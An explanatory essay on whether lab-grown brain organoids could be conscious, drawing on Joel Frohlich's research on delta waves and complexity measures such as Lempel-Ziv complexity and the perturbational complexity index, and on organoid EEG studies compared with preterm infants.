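# Joel Frohlich on whether lab-grown brain organoids could be conscious

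## Frohlich's question and why it is hard to answer

Cerebral organoids are pieces of brain-like tissue, a few millimetres across, that researchers grow from human stem cells. Laboratories use them mainly to model disorders of the developing brain. Their neurons fire and connect with one another, and some of their electrical rhythms resemble the EEG of babies born early. (EEG, or electroencephalography, records the brain's summed electrical activity from the scalp.) This resemblance has led neuroscientists and philosophers to ask whether an organoid could be conscious, and how anyone would find out.

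Joel Frohlich is a neuroscientist who works on a related problem, how to tell from brain signals whether people are conscious when they cannot say so. He received his doctorate from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 2018, according to *About Joel Frohlich*, a profile on a Springer Nature community site. As a doctoral student he looked for EEG markers of neurodevelopmental disorders. A biography from those years at The Creativity Post lists him as editor-in-chief of Knowing Neurons, a science communication website. After his doctorate, he spent three years studying consciousness in Martin Monti's laboratory at UCLA, then moved to Germany to work on brain stimulation. Nautilus' author page *Joel Frohlich* describes him as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Tübingen's Institute for Neuromodulation and Neurotechnology, but its newest article is from April 2024, so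 he may have moved since.

A search found no writing by Frohlich on organoids, so this account of his position relies on his work on human brains, chiefly *Consciousness Among Delta Waves*, a 2021 review by Frohlich, Toker and Monti. Any application of that work to organoids is an inference and should not be attributed to him.

Delta waves are slow brain rhythms of about 1 to 4 cycles a second. Large ones appear in deep sleep, anaesthesia, coma and generalised seizures, so many researchers came to treat them as a sign of unconsciousness. In their review, Frohlich and colleagues collected exceptions. Children with Angelman syndrome, a rare developmental disorder, have very large delta waves while awake and engaging with other people. In one group of 90 patients under the anaesthetic propofol, three squeezed a hand on command while the front of the brain was producing strong delta waves. Frohlich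 and colleagues conclude that large slow waves do not prove unconsciousness, and that researchers should also measure how complex the signal is. If that holds for organoids, a slow, sleep-like rhythm in the tissue would not rule out consciousness, but it would not be evidence for it either. Researchers recognised the exceptions from what patients did or later reported, and an organoid cannot respond to commands or report an experience.

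### What an organoid is

Kenneth Kosik, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, explains in Live Science's *'We can't answer these questions'* that researchers can turn anyone's skin cells into pluripotent stem cells, which can develop into many types of cell, and then steer those towards becoming neurons. Kosik writes in *What the Tiny Cluster of Brain Cells in My Lab Are Telling Me* that the cells grow in a gel. They organise themselves in three dimensions, following part of the programme that builds a brain in the womb.

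According to slides by the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, organoids grown for 9 to 12 months are several millimetres across and contain up to a million cells. These include neurons that excite their neighbours, neurons that inhibit them, supporting cells called glia, and immature cells that have yet to specialise. The neurons' gene expression resembles that of neurons in the developing forebrain during the first and second trimesters of pregnancy. Lavazza (2020), in *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness*, gives a much higher count, tens of millions of cells, for organoids of about the same size. Both figures are far below the roughly 86 billion neurons in the adult human brain.

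Besides being small, organoids have no body and no blood vessels. Lavazza calls the lack of blood vessels the greatest limit on their further development. Without a blood supply, oxygen and nutrients have to seep in from the surface, and too little would reach the core of a larger organoid. Organoids also lack the layout of a whole brain, in which regions form in fixed positions along a front-to-back axis and connect over long distances. The popular name "mini brain" arguably exaggerates their resemblance to a brain for this reason, though the gap is narrowing, since some laboratories now grow organoids with several brain regions.

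The usual statement that organoids have no senses needs a small correction. *Advances and applications of brain organoids in central nervous system disorders* cites 2017 work by Quadrato and colleagues, who kept organoids alive for more than nine months and found cells resembling the eye's photoreceptors, which responded to light. On the output side, the neuroscientist Alysson Muotri has connected organoids to walking robots, according to Scientific American's *Can Lab-Grown Brains Become Conscious?* Neither case comes close to an animal seeing and moving, since a patch of light-sensitive cells is not an eye and the experimenters, not the tissue, made the link to the robot. But both cases show that organoids are isolated because of how laboratories usually keep them, which experimenters can change.

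Kosik still thinks the isolation matters. He told Live Science that an organoid without eyes or ears has no experience to encode, and he thinks organoids are unlikely to be conscious any time soon. The title of his 2024 article, *Why brain organoids are not conscious yet*, leaves open the possibility that they could be later.

### What "conscious" means here

Frohlich and colleagues define a person as conscious at a given moment if there is "something it is like" to be that person at that moment, a phrase the philosopher Thomas Nagel made famous. There is something it is like to taste coffee or have a nightmare, but presumably nothing it is like to be under deep anaesthesia.

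Under this definition, someone can be conscious without any observer being able to tell, as in complete locked-in syndrome, in which a paralysed patient cannot move even the eyes. Someone can also be unconscious while a scanner still picks up the brain's response to a sound or a touch. Neural activity is therefore not enough for consciousness, even when it follows a stimulus in an orderly way. If an organoid's cells react to a flash of light, that does not show that it is conscious.

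Consciousness in this sense does not require a concept of oneself or the ability to reflect on one's own mental states. Frohlich and Bayne (2024) draw this distinction in a review of consciousness in early life, because calling an infant conscious would otherwise sound like calling it self-aware. They judge that consciousness is probably in place by five months of age, if not earlier. In *New research sheds fresh light on the mystery of infant consciousness*, a post about an earlier review with Tim Bayne and others, Frohlich writes that there is evidence for some form of experience by birth, and perhaps in late pregnancy. If either judgement is right, a fairly immature brain can have experiences, and an organoid's inability to think about itself is not enough reason to dismiss the question of whether it is conscious.

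Consciousness is also distinct from intelligence. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, whom the Allen Institute's slides cite, describes this as the difference between being and doing. Frohlich applied the same distinction to machines in a 2019 Nautilus article on how to tell whether an AI is conscious. According to Mind Matters' *How WOULD We Know If an AI Is Conscious?*, he used the "philosophical zombie", an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no inner life, to argue that a computer could handle many difficult tasks without experiencing anything. The organoid is close to the reverse case, because it does almost nothing but the worry is that it might feel something. *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research* places the line for restricting experiments at the onset of experience rather than at any level of ability.

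### Why behaviour is poor evidence

Our evidence that another person is conscious is nearly always something they do, such as answering a question or blinking when a doctor asks them to. Some patients who cannot move respond by performing a mental task on request, such as imagining an action, and a brain scanner detects the resulting activity. Frohlich and colleagues accept both kinds of response as evidence. They write that, in practice, a recognisably voluntary response is the only way to establish that someone other than oneself is conscious.

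They also call this approach inherently flawed, because it treats a lack of evidence for consciousness as evidence that consciousness is absent. A patient who fails to respond at a bedside examination may be unconscious, but may also be paralysed, deaf, confused or unable to follow the instruction, and the result looks the same in every case. In the studies they cite, between 9 and 43 per cent of patients with disorders of consciousness, such as the vegetative state, may be covertly conscious. For general anaesthesia, the figure is 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of procedures if researchers count patients who remember something afterwards, but far higher if they count patients who respond to a command after the anaesthetic has taken hold. Some people are evidently conscious for a time and then forget it.

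Frohlich begins *When does the first spark of human consciousness ignite?* by noting that surgeons were operating on many infants without anaesthesia as recently as the 1980s. This history is a warning, because a baby's lack of speech is no evidence that it feels nothing, and treating it as evidence harmed babies.

The flaw also affects the science. Nearly every study in the 2021 review used behaviour to decide who was conscious, which the authors acknowledge as a limitation of their own argument. If researchers have checked a brain signal only against behaviour, any errors in judging consciousness by behaviour carry over to the signal. With patients, researchers can reduce the error by repeating the examination or waiting to see what a patient remembers on recovery, but neither method works on something that has never shown any behaviour.

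### Islands of awareness

In *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (2020), Bayne, Seth and Massimini call the extreme case an "island of awareness", a conscious system whose experiences do not depend on sensory input from the world or the body, and which cannot express them through movement. They do not claim to have found one, but they argue that such islands are possible on most current theories, and that surgery and bioengineering may soon create them or may already have done so.

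They build the case from partial disconnections. People who go blind can still dream in pictures, so visual experience does not need working eyes. Patients with locked-in syndrome are fully conscious but can barely move. Ketamine at some doses blocks sensation enough for surgeons to operate, yet patients may wake and describe vivid and sometimes terrifying experiences. The closest case to an island is a severe form of Guillain–Barré syndrome, an inflammation of the nerves that can paralyse the whole body and block much of its sensation. It can look like brain death. Some patients who recovered remembered being vividly conscious during it, though in an altered state.

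This is good evidence that a brain can be conscious with very little input or output. But all of these brains had already been conscious in the ordinary way, and the best evidence about the time they were cut off came from people who could describe it afterwards. We can't get such reports from an island of awareness. Bayne and colleagues consider three places where an island might occur.

The first is a brain kept going outside the body. In 2019 Vrselja and colleagues removed pigs' brains up to four hours after death and connected them to BrainEx, a system that supplied oxygen and nutrients. Circulation and many cell functions returned for several hours, and the team saw spontaneous activity at synapses, the junctions between neurons. They saw no sign of organised activity across the brain, but the solution flowing through the brains contained an agent that suppresses neural activity, which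 weakens that result. A repeat at body temperature without the suppressant might give quite different results.

The second is the hemisphere disconnected in a hemispherotomy, an operation for severe childhood epilepsy. Surgeons cut the damaged hemisphere's connections to the rest of the brain but leave it in the skull with its blood supply intact. The child still talks and plays using the other hemisphere, but little is known about what the disconnected one does. Experiments on isolated slabs of cortex, the brain's outer layer, offer a hint. A piece of 10 by 6 millimetres produced only an occasional discharge, while one of 30 by 20 millimetres settled into a rhythm of about one cycle a second, much like that of dreamless sleep. Bayne and colleagues suggest that the slabs may be missing input from deeper structures such as the thalamus, and that artificial stimulation might replace it. Whether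 that could restore consciousness depends on what the deeper structures do. If they only switch the cortex on, something else could do that. If their activity is part of consciousness itself, an isolated hemisphere could never be conscious, and neither could an organoid made only of cortex.

The third case is the organoid, which Bayne and colleagues think raises difficulties that the other two do not. An organoid has never had any contact with the outside world. If a brain needs a history of such contact to become conscious, organoids are excluded however large they grow. (Some philosophers hold a stronger view, that consciousness extends into the body and its surroundings, which would rule out islands altogether.) In the organoid's favor, it grows as an intact whole, whereas the pig's brain has been damaged by death and removal, and the hemisphere by disease and surgery. Bayne and colleagues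 leave the question open.

The organoid's missing history also makes it the hardest of the three to test. The pig's brain and the child's hemisphere both belonged to a conscious animal or person, so an investigator can ask whether that consciousness has survived. The investigator can also compare the pig's brain with a living pig's, and the child's disconnected hemisphere with the connected one. A test that stimulates the tissue and measures the complexity of the response would at least have a reference point. An organoid was never part of an animal or person, so it has no earlier conscious state to compare it with. Its nearest relative is the brain of a fetus, but a fetus has a body and receives touch and sound. Whether a fetus is conscious, and from what month, is still an open question in Frohlich's own field.

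## What the brain waves of organoids show

Most writing about brain waves in organoids goes back to one experiment from Alysson Muotri's laboratory at the University of California, San Diego. Trujillo, Gao and colleagues (2019) described it in *Complex oscillatory waves emerging from cortical organoids model early human brain network development*. Other laboratories had already shown that organoids resemble the developing brain in their cells and gene activity. Trujillo and colleagues followed their organoids for about ten months to see whether organised electrical activity would develop too.

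### Growing and recording the organoids

The team began with stem cells derived from people who served as healthy controls. They kept the stem cells in a rotating dish so that the cells clumped into balls, and over about a month they changed the chemicals in the fluid to steer them towards becoming cortex. After that, the organoids needed only fresh fluid every three or four days.

At one month, more than 70 per cent of the cells were still progenitors, which divide to produce neurons and glia. By three to six months, most were either glia or neurons that release glutamate, the chemical that neurons mainly use to excite one another. Neurons that release GABA, the main inhibitory chemical, appeared late and made up about 15 per cent of the neurons at ten months.

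When the organoids were six weeks old, the team placed two or three of them in each of eight wells, on a grid of 64 electrodes spaced a fifth of a millimetre apart. From the eighth week, they recorded for four minutes once a week. The slow part of the signal gave them the local field potential, the summed activity of nearby cells, and the fast part gave them spikes, the brief pulses neurons produce when they fire. The electrodes were too far apart to show which neuron had produced a spike, so the team added up the spikes across each well.

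### From bursts to a rhythm

At two months the organoids were quiet most of the time. About once every 20 seconds, many neurons fired together in what Trujillo and colleagues call a network event. From four months, a second peak of firing appeared 300 to 500 milliseconds after the first. By six months, each event contained a run of peaks at two to three a second, which is in the delta range. The "brain waves" in the headlines were these few peaks, inside a burst that nearly always ended within two and a half seconds, with silence before and after.

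Neurospheres, which are simpler balls of neurons, did not develop the rhythm, so packing neurons into a sphere is not enough to produce it.

After six months, the pattern became less regular. To measure this, the team divided the standard deviation of the gaps between events by the average gap. The result is 0 if the events are evenly spaced and about 1 if they come at random. It rose from near 0 at two months to about 1 at ten months, and the events also became less similar to one another. Trujillo and colleagues describe this as growing complexity but say they do not know its biological cause. Small differences between the starting cells might contribute, as might how an organoid sat on the electrodes.

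Trujillo and colleagues also found that the slow rhythm was coupled to faster activity. During network events, the strength of the signal between 100 and 400 cycles a second varied with the phase of the delta wave more than it did in quiet periods. Some neuroscientists think this kind of coupling helps distant brain regions communicate. A simpler interpretation for the organoid is that the fast activity reflects many neurons firing rather than a separate rhythm. The coupling would then mean that neurons fired more at some points of the slow wave than at others, which is roughly what one would expect if their joint firing produces the wave. Trujillo and colleagues do not assign the coupling a function.

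To find out what drove the events, the team added drugs to six-month-old organoids in four wells. Drugs that block glutamate receptors abolished the synchronised events, as did baclofen, which activates one type of GABA receptor. Bicuculline, which blocks another type, made the events more frequent and left their first peak as high as before, but the later peaks disappeared. The neurons therefore need glutamate to fire together and GABA to turn a single burst into a rhythm. This is good evidence that the waves come from a working network of synapses, but not that the organoids are conscious, since glutamate and GABA play similar roles in a brain under anaesthesia.

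### The comparison with preterm infants

The EEG of babies born early has long quiet stretches broken by large bursts that last a few seconds, a pattern doctors call *tracé discontinu*. The quiet stretches get shorter as the baby approaches full term, and a healthy adult's EEG is continuous. Because the organoids also alternated between silence and bursts, Trujillo and colleagues tested how closely the organoids' activity resembled the EEG of preterm babies.

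The team used a public dataset of 567 recordings from 39 preterm infants, at 24 to 38 weeks after the start of the mother's last period. The dataset listed 23 EEG features for each recording, and the team kept the 12 that they could sensibly calculate for an organoid. They dropped features such as the synchrony between the two hemispheres, since an organoid has no hemispheres. Nine of the 12 described the timing of the bursts, such as how many occurred in an hour, how long they lasted and how long the gaps were. The other three gave the relative strength of different rhythms.

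Next they fitted a regression model to the infants' data. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to estimate the infant's age. After finding the weights that worked best for infants, the team applied the same weights to the organoids' features. If the organoids were developing in a similar way, the model should give higher ages to older organoids.

The model estimated age poorly for organoids under 25 weeks old. (A figure heading in the same paper puts the change at 28 weeks.) The infant data used to fit the model began at about that age, so younger organoids fell outside its range. After 25 weeks, the average estimate followed the organoids' real time in culture fairly well, though single estimates scattered widely. The team also tried the model on mouse neurons, flat cultures of human neurons and cultured cells from human fetal brains. The estimated age did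 not rise significantly with the real age in any of these, only in the organoids and in infants whose data the team had held back from the fitting.

The controls strengthen the result by showing that the model does not produce a human-like trend from just any dish of neurons. But the test is lenient, because Trujillo and colleagues scored the model by correlation, which depends on whether older organoids get higher estimates. A model can score well this way and still be many weeks off in individual cases.

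The comparison also used only features that organoids and infants have in common, and even those matched only partly. The number of bursts per hour rose in both, but the typical length of a burst changed differently. A chart that estimates children's ages from their heights would also put a growing sapling's measurements in the right order, but that would not mean the sapling was turning into a child. The model picked up a shared trend in the timing of bursts, which may well reflect a genetic timetable that developing cortex follows without input from the senses, as Trujillo and colleagues suggest. Their organoids were about a million times smaller than a human brain, and they explicitly do not claim "functional equivalence" between an organoid and a full cortex, whether a newborn's or an adult's.

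The comparison provides no evidence that similar brains have similar experiences. The model estimates age and contains no information about what the infants felt, or whether they felt anything. People disagree about whether a baby at 28 weeks has experiences, so even a perfect match with that baby's EEG would not settle whether the organoid has them.

Press reports often skipped these steps. Discover quotes one headline from the week of publication, "Mini-brains grown in a lab show neural activity like preterm babies", which is misleading unless "like" refers to the timing of bursts. Freethink wrote that brain waves convey "emotions, actions, and thoughts", but large brain waves also appear in coma. Scientific American called the organoids' activity "brain-wide" and said that coordinated activity of this type is one of the properties of a conscious brain. But an organoid is not a whole brain,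 and the second claim is closer to backwards, since the most strongly coordinated activity in human brains occurs in deep sleep and epileptic seizures. The Allen Institute's slides also compare the organoid signal to aspects of the preterm EEG, but they say there is no reason to believe that the organoids of 2020 were conscious "in any meaningful sense".

### Later recordings

The San Diego organoids had few inhibitory neurons, and those appeared late. Samarasinghe, Miranda and colleagues at UCLA addressed this in *Identification of neural oscillations and epileptiform changes in human brain organoids* (2021). They separately grew two kinds of organoid, one resembling cortex and the other resembling the ganglionic eminence, a deeper region of the fetal brain where many inhibitory neurons are born. When the team placed the two side by side, they fused, and inhibitory neurons migrated into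 the cortical part until they made up about a quarter of its cells, close to the proportion in a mammal's cortex.

These fused organoids produced several rhythms at once, ranging from 1 to 100 cycles a second, a much richer variety than a single delta rhythm. Organoids fused from two cortical pieces produced none that the team could detect. The team made the recordings in fluid containing a little kainate, a drug that excites neurons and helps bring out oscillations. It is unclear how much of the variety would appear without the drug.

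The same team then grew fused organoids from the cells of two people with Rett syndrome, a genetic disorder that impairs movement and thinking and often causes seizures. In females with the disorder, some cells use a healthy copy of the affected gene, so the researchers could grow affected and unaffected organoids from the same person. In the affected organoids, according to the review *Functional Neural Networks in Human Brain Organoids*, neurons spontaneously produced large, synchronised surges of calcium, a hallmark of epileptic activity. An experimental drug, pifithrin-α, partly restored the normal pattern.

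The Rett organoids are the best demonstration so far that electrical patterns in a dish can correspond to something in patients. But this correspondence implies little about whether the organoids have a mind, because a faulty gene and a disturbed network are enough to explain the seizure-like activity, whether or not the tissue felt anything.

Sharf, van der Molen, Kosik and colleagues (2022) examined organoid activity in finer detail in *Functional neuronal circuitry and oscillatory dynamics in human brain organoids*. They laid organoid slices half a millimetre thick on a chip with 26,400 electrodes and recorded from the 1,020 most active. The electrodes were close enough together to distinguish individual neurons, including 131 in one slice. The team found a few strong connections among many more weak ones, a pattern also seen in the visual cortex.

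They found theta waves, at four to eight cycles a second. Across four organoids, an average of 28 per cent of the neurons tended to fire at a particular point in the theta cycle. The field potentials vanished when the team blocked the synapses and the sodium channels that neurons need to fire, so the waves were not an artefact of the equipment. Diazepam, a sedative sold as Valium, reduced theta activity across the slice, much as it does in the human EEG. Diazepam strengthens the effect of GABA, and tissue with GABA receptors should respond to it whether or not the tissue has experiences, so the reduction does not show that anything was falling asleep.

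### Why delta waves usually signal unconsciousness

Before they turn to the exceptions, Frohlich and colleagues explain why large delta waves usually go with unconsciousness.

In deep sleep, neurons in the cortex alternate between an "up state", in which they can fire, and a "down state", in which they fall silent together. A down state can last up to half a second in deep sleep and several seconds under anaesthesia. Because so many cells switch at once, their small voltages add up to a large, slow wave at the scalp. In a living brain, the thalamus appears to start the process. Its cells begin to fire in bursts, which cuts the cortex off from the senses and can make it alternate between the two states.

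Many theories hold that a conscious brain needs its parts to do different things while still exchanging signals, which is hard if large areas keep going silent in unison. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, whom Frohlich and colleagues quote, compares the waking brain to a pluralistic society and the brain in dreamless sleep to a totalitarian one, in which everybody raises and lowers an arm together.

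The evidence for the link is broad, but almost all of it is correlational. Delta waves are strongest in patients in a vegetative state, weaker in those who show minimal signs of consciousness, and weakest in healthy people. In absence seizures, in which a person blanks out for a few seconds, larger changes in the EEG accompany a greater loss of responsiveness. A few researchers have altered delta waves directly with brain stimulation and seen changes in sleep or alertness, but stimulation affects many circuits at once, so the waves may not have caused the changes.

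Slices of cortex in a dish also alternate between up and down states, even without a thalamus. Cortical tissue can evidently produce a slow rhythm by itself, so it is unsurprising that an organoid made of cortex-like tissue does too. It is unclear whether the organoid's delta peaks are the same kind of up and down states, because the San Diego drug tests show only that the peaks depend on glutamate and GABA.

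### Large delta waves in conscious people

The clearest counterexample comes from Frohlich's own research on Angelman syndrome. He and other colleagues compared the EEGs of 58 children with the disorder and 48 without it. At 2.8 cycles a second, power was more than 1,000 per cent higher in the children with the disorder. When awake, children with Angelman syndrome imitate demonstrated actions as much as other children do, and some communicate with gestures or devices. Their delta waves continue day and night, although the EEG signal becomes less complex when they sleep.

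The 3 patients in 90 who squeezed a hand on command under propofol are a smaller but more striking case, because the drug is meant to remove consciousness. Doctors gave the command after placing a breathing tube, and addressed each patient by name. The 90 include every patient tested, whatever their EEG, so the result does not show that 3 per cent of patients with delta waves are conscious.

Some researchers believe that consciousness depends mainly on the back of the cortex. If so, the delta waves in the anaesthesia case would be irrelevant, because those patients had them at the front. Frohlich and colleagues respond with the case of a 62-year-old man who was delirious after heart surgery. He was awake, and when his eyes were open, his large delta waves appeared over the back of the head. He is only one patient, but the Angelman recordings support the same conclusion, because the waves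 in them cover the whole scalp. Frohlich, Mediano and colleagues (2023) later extended the argument to several classes of drugs in *Paradoxical pharmacological dissociations result from drugs that enhance delta oscillations but preserve consciousness*.

Frohlich and colleagues think people can be conscious despite slow brain waves because much of the cortex often stays active. Electrodes on the scalp pick up a blend of signals from millions of cells, and a few tightly synchronised patches can dominate it and mask activity elsewhere. The researchers compare this to a chanting crowd that drowns out the conversations in a stadium. In Angelman syndrome, the cells may also produce larger voltages than usual because they have fewer of the small spines on which synapses form. In dreams and under drugs such as ketamine, the slow waves may come from sensory areas that have stopped responding to the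 outside world, and so mark a loss of contact with one's surroundings rather than a loss of consciousness.

Frohlich and colleagues do not discuss organoids, and their stadium explanation fits organoid recordings poorly. The electrodes sit against the tissue, so there is no skull to blur the signal. In the San Diego recordings, nearly every active channel picked up more firing during a network event, and there was little firing between events. So at six months there is little sign of a busy background that the slow wave could be hiding. However, the sixty-four electrodes detect only the cells near them, and the conclusion is less certain for the later, more irregular activity.

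The idea about lost contact applies more easily to organoids, which have no contact with their surroundings, but it doesn't help decide whether they are conscious. If slow waves can accompany disconnection as well as unconsciousness, an organoid should show them whether or not it has experiences.

Some theorists have also suggested that experience might occur in brief moments during up states, separated by gaps. Frohlich and colleagues doubt this for waking people, whose experience seems continuous. That objection doesn't apply to organoids, so on this view a burst of a second or two could in principle be enough for experience. No recording supports or excludes the idea.

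The human exceptions also aren't positive evidence that an organoid has experiences, since they all involve a whole brain with a thalamus and a history of ordinary waking life. Even in these people, the waves were an unreliable sign of consciousness. If the children with Angelman syndrome had been unable to move, a neurologist would probably have wrongly concluded from their EEG alone that they were unconscious.

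## How measures of consciousness might be applied to an organoid

Frohlich and colleagues advise researchers to measure the complexity of an EEG signal alongside its delta waves. Their best example is again Angelman syndrome, in which complexity falls during sleep. One measure that fell was Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts the distinct patterns in a signal. Delta power also rises during sleep, but that effect was moderate and smaller than the fall in Lempel-Ziv complexity.

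Sleep is an imperfect stand-in for unconsciousness, since adults woken from non-REM sleep report some kind of experience more often than not. Still, complexity tracked the change from waking to sleep better than the slow waves did. Frohlich and colleagues also warn against judging complexity by eye, a caution that presumably applies to pictures of an organoid's delta peaks too.

### Lempel-Ziv complexity

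To calculate Lempel-Ziv complexity, a researcher first turns the signal into a string of zeros and ones, for instance by writing 1 whenever the voltage is above its average and 0 otherwise. A program then reads the string from left to right and cuts it into phrases, ending each phrase as soon as it forms a sequence that has not occurred before. The complexity is the number of phrases.

Take the string 0101010101010101. The first phrase is 0 and the second is 1, since both are new. After that the string only repeats itself, so the program never reaches a new sequence, and the remaining 14 digits count as one phrase. The total is 3. The string 0001101001000101 is just as long, but it splits into 0, 001, 10, 100, 1000 and 101, which makes 6. (The last phrase is not new, but the string ends there.)

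In the studies that Frohlich and colleagues review, the measure separated conscious from anaesthetised people with 100 per cent accuracy in a group of 7, and with 91 to 100 per cent accuracy, depending on the anaesthetic, in a group of 27. In ten epilepsy patients with electrodes inside the brain, it fell during non-REM sleep but not during REM sleep, when people are most likely to dream.

The measure's weakness is that random noise scores highest. A long run of coin tosses contains very little repetition, so it splits into more phrases than almost any other string of the same length. This matters more for an organoid than for a living person, whose brain is known to be capable of consciousness.

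An organoid could get a high score for at least two reasons that aren't evidence of consciousness. First, the tissue is nearly silent between bursts, so the electrodes pick up mostly electrical noise. If the researcher sets the threshold between 0 and 1 at the average voltage, the noise crosses it constantly and produces a random-looking string, so a quiet organoid could outscore an active one. Second, the older San Diego organoids burst at irregular intervals, which would probably raise the score regardless of what caused the irregularity.

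One experiment with rats suggests that complexity might be high without consciousness in a whole brain too. Researchers kept the rats under anaesthesia and stimulated the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, with a drug that acts on the acetylcholine system. Complexity returned to its waking level, but the rats still did not move spontaneously. When the researchers stimulated the prefrontal cortex instead, both complexity and movement returned. Frohlich and colleagues reply that the motionless rats may have been conscious, perhaps dreaming. The researchers had looked only for spontaneous movement and had not tested whether the rats reacted to anything. The reply is reasonable, but it also shows how hard it is to refute a measure of consciousness when nobody can check the result independently.

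### The perturbational complexity index

The perturbational complexity index, or PCI, avoids most of the noise problem by measuring the brain's response to a pulse instead of its ongoing activity. Casali and colleagues introduced it in 2013. A magnetic coil against the head delivers a brief pulse that makes neurons in one patch of cortex fire, and an EEG records the response. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* describes the method as using 62 EEG channels and the first 300 milliseconds after the pulse.

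A computer model then estimates which parts of the cortex produced the signal, and a statistical test picks out the activity that the pulse caused. The result is a grid of zeros and ones, with a row for each place in the cortex and a column for each moment. A 1 means that this place was significantly active at that moment. The program reads the grid as one long string and counts its phrases, as in the example above. Finally, it adjusts the count for the size of the grid and the share of 1s:

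PCI = (c × log₂ L) / (L × H)

Here c is the number of phrases, L is the number of entries in the grid, and H equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the share of entries that are 1. H is 1 when half the entries are 1s and approaches 0 when nearly all the entries are the same. For a large grid, a random arrangement with the same share of 1s would score about 1, and a very repetitive one close to 0.

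Noise has little effect on the index because it is not synchronized with the pulse. When researchers average recordings from many pulses, the noise mostly cancels out, and the test turns any remaining noise into zeros. A score can be low because the response stays near where the pulse landed, which leaves most of the grid empty, or because it spreads but looks the same everywhere, which makes the grid easy to compress. A high score requires activity that spreads and differs from place to place.

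Patients in a vegetative state have PCI scores between 0.19 and 0.31, and patients who show minimal signs of consciousness score between 0.32 and 0.49. The usual cut-off is 0.31. In the largest test that Frohlich and colleagues report, PCI correctly classified all 150 cases, which included responsive people and people who were unresponsive in non-REM sleep or under anaesthesia. Researchers have not tested Lempel-Ziv complexity without a pulse on nearly as many people, so it is unclear how much the pulse improves accuracy in humans.

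The ketamine results are arguably more impressive than the 150 cases. People given anaesthetic doses of ketamine stopped responding, but their PCI stayed at or only slightly below its waking level, and all of them later recalled dreams. So PCI matched their reports rather than their behaviour. In ten volunteers, lower doses clearly raised the complexity of spontaneous brain activity but did not significantly raise PCI. The researchers speculated that PCI reflects the brain's capacity for consciousness, while the complexity of spontaneous activity reflects how rich the experience is. If they are right, PCI is the more relevant measure for an organoid, because the question is whether the organoid has any capacity for experience.

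### Replacing the zap with a beep

Frohlich's closest research to the organoid problem is his work on fetuses and infants, who cannot follow instructions or report an experience. *Markers of consciousness in infants* (Frohlich and Bayne, 2024) rules out magnetic pulses for very young brains on ethical grounds. An earlier proposal, *Not with a "zap" but with a "beep"* (Frohlich, Bayne, Crone and colleagues, 2023), would instead use a sound, a flash or a smell as the pulse and then compress the brain's response in the usual way. Frohlich and his colleagues suggest that experience could begin at 26 weeks of pregnancy at the earliest, when the thalamus connects to the cortex.

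No one had properly carried out this sensory version of PCI by the time of the 2024 review, but Frohlich and his colleagues had tried something simpler. They played sound sequences to fetuses late in pregnancy and to newborns, and recorded the responses with magnetoencephalography, which detects the brain's weak magnetic fields. For the fetuses, according to Helmholtz Munich's *New insights into human brain development*, the sensors form a curved array that fits the mother's abdomen.

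The complexity of the responses fell as the fetuses got older, particularly in males. Frohlich writes in his essay on the first spark of consciousness that this was "not what we expected". Other studies had found that the complexity of infants' spontaneous activity rises around birth, and that it is higher in active sleep, the infant counterpart of REM sleep, than in quiet sleep, much as one would predict from adults. Frohlich and Bayne say that further studies are needed to explain the discrepancy. They point out that PCI could not be calculated in the fetal study because it analysed a one-dimensional signal, which contains no information about how activity differs from place to place.

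Complexity in a developing brain probably depends on how mature the brain is, as well as on consciousness. If it measured only consciousness, the fetal result would mean that fetuses become less conscious as birth approaches, which is hard to believe. *Neural complexity in preterm infants is predicted by developmental variables* (Semeia, Zaylaa and colleagues, 2025), on which Frohlich is the last author, describes complexity as a likely marker of brain maturation. An organoid's score could therefore rise or fall over the months just because its cells are maturing. The choice of formula also matters, since *Evaluating Complexity of Fetal MEG Signals* compared several complexity measures on fetal recordings and they did not all give the same result.

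Infants under spinal anaesthesia, which blocks most sensation from the body, show brain activity that resembles sleep. A young brain may therefore need sensory input to stay conscious, and Frohlich thinks that a fetus before the third trimester, with almost no sensory pathways to its cortex, is probably in something like deep sleep. If it is conscious, he suggests, its experience may have no content, or its immature brain may hold several separate minds. Frohlich applies this argument only to fetuses, but extending it to organoids takes only a small inference, because an organoid is at least as cut off from sensory input as such a fetus and usually much smaller. On this view, before measuring an organoid, one should expect it to be unconscious, and only strong evidence should change that expectation.

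### Taking an organoid through the procedure

Lavazza and Marcello Massimini have also proposed measuring consciousness in organoids, based on integrated information theory, which inspired PCI. *Beyond mimicry*, a framework for evaluating artificial systems, suggests adapting PCI to organoids by stimulating them through microelectrodes. A search found no published attempt to do this, so how it would go has to be inferred from the human procedure and existing organoid recordings.

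Delivering the pulse is the easy part, because an organoid has no skull and a researcher can pass a small current through one of the electrodes beneath it. But the current may briefly swamp the neighbouring electrodes. When researchers stimulated the brain of an epilepsy patient, this kind of interference prevented them from confirming whether they had induced a delta rhythm.

Light would avoid the interference. Lavazza (2021), in *'Consciousnessoids'*, describes organoids that grow simple optic vesicles, the structures from which eyes develop, and respond to light of different intensities. Shining light on them would be the equivalent of the beep, but it would test only the tissue connected to the light-sensitive cells, so a weak response might mean only that the connections were poor. Lavazza also describes joined organoids in which researchers used light to activate cortical neurons directly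 and saw activity in the part that resembles the striatum, a deeper region of the brain. Activating neurons directly is closer to the zap and is probably the better choice.

Recording is harder. The San Diego organoids shared wells, and activity cannot spread through synapses between separate organoids, so a single score for a well would not describe any one organoid. Each organoid would need its own electrode array, and a flat array touches only the underside. Kosik's group used a chip with far more electrodes but recorded from slices, and slicing cuts some of the connections that PCI is meant to test.

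The researcher must also choose how long to record after each pulse. In people, 300 milliseconds is enough. In the San Diego organoids, the second peak of a burst came 300 to 500 milliseconds after the first, so a 300-millisecond window would miss most of a burst. A longer window would include it, but would also record more bursts that the pulse didn't cause.

A six-month-old San Diego organoid would probably score low. The pulse might well set off a network event, and nearly every active electrode picked up more firing during such events. Most rows of the grid would then look alike, so the grid would compress well. Scores for older organoids and fused ones are harder to predict because their activity is more varied.

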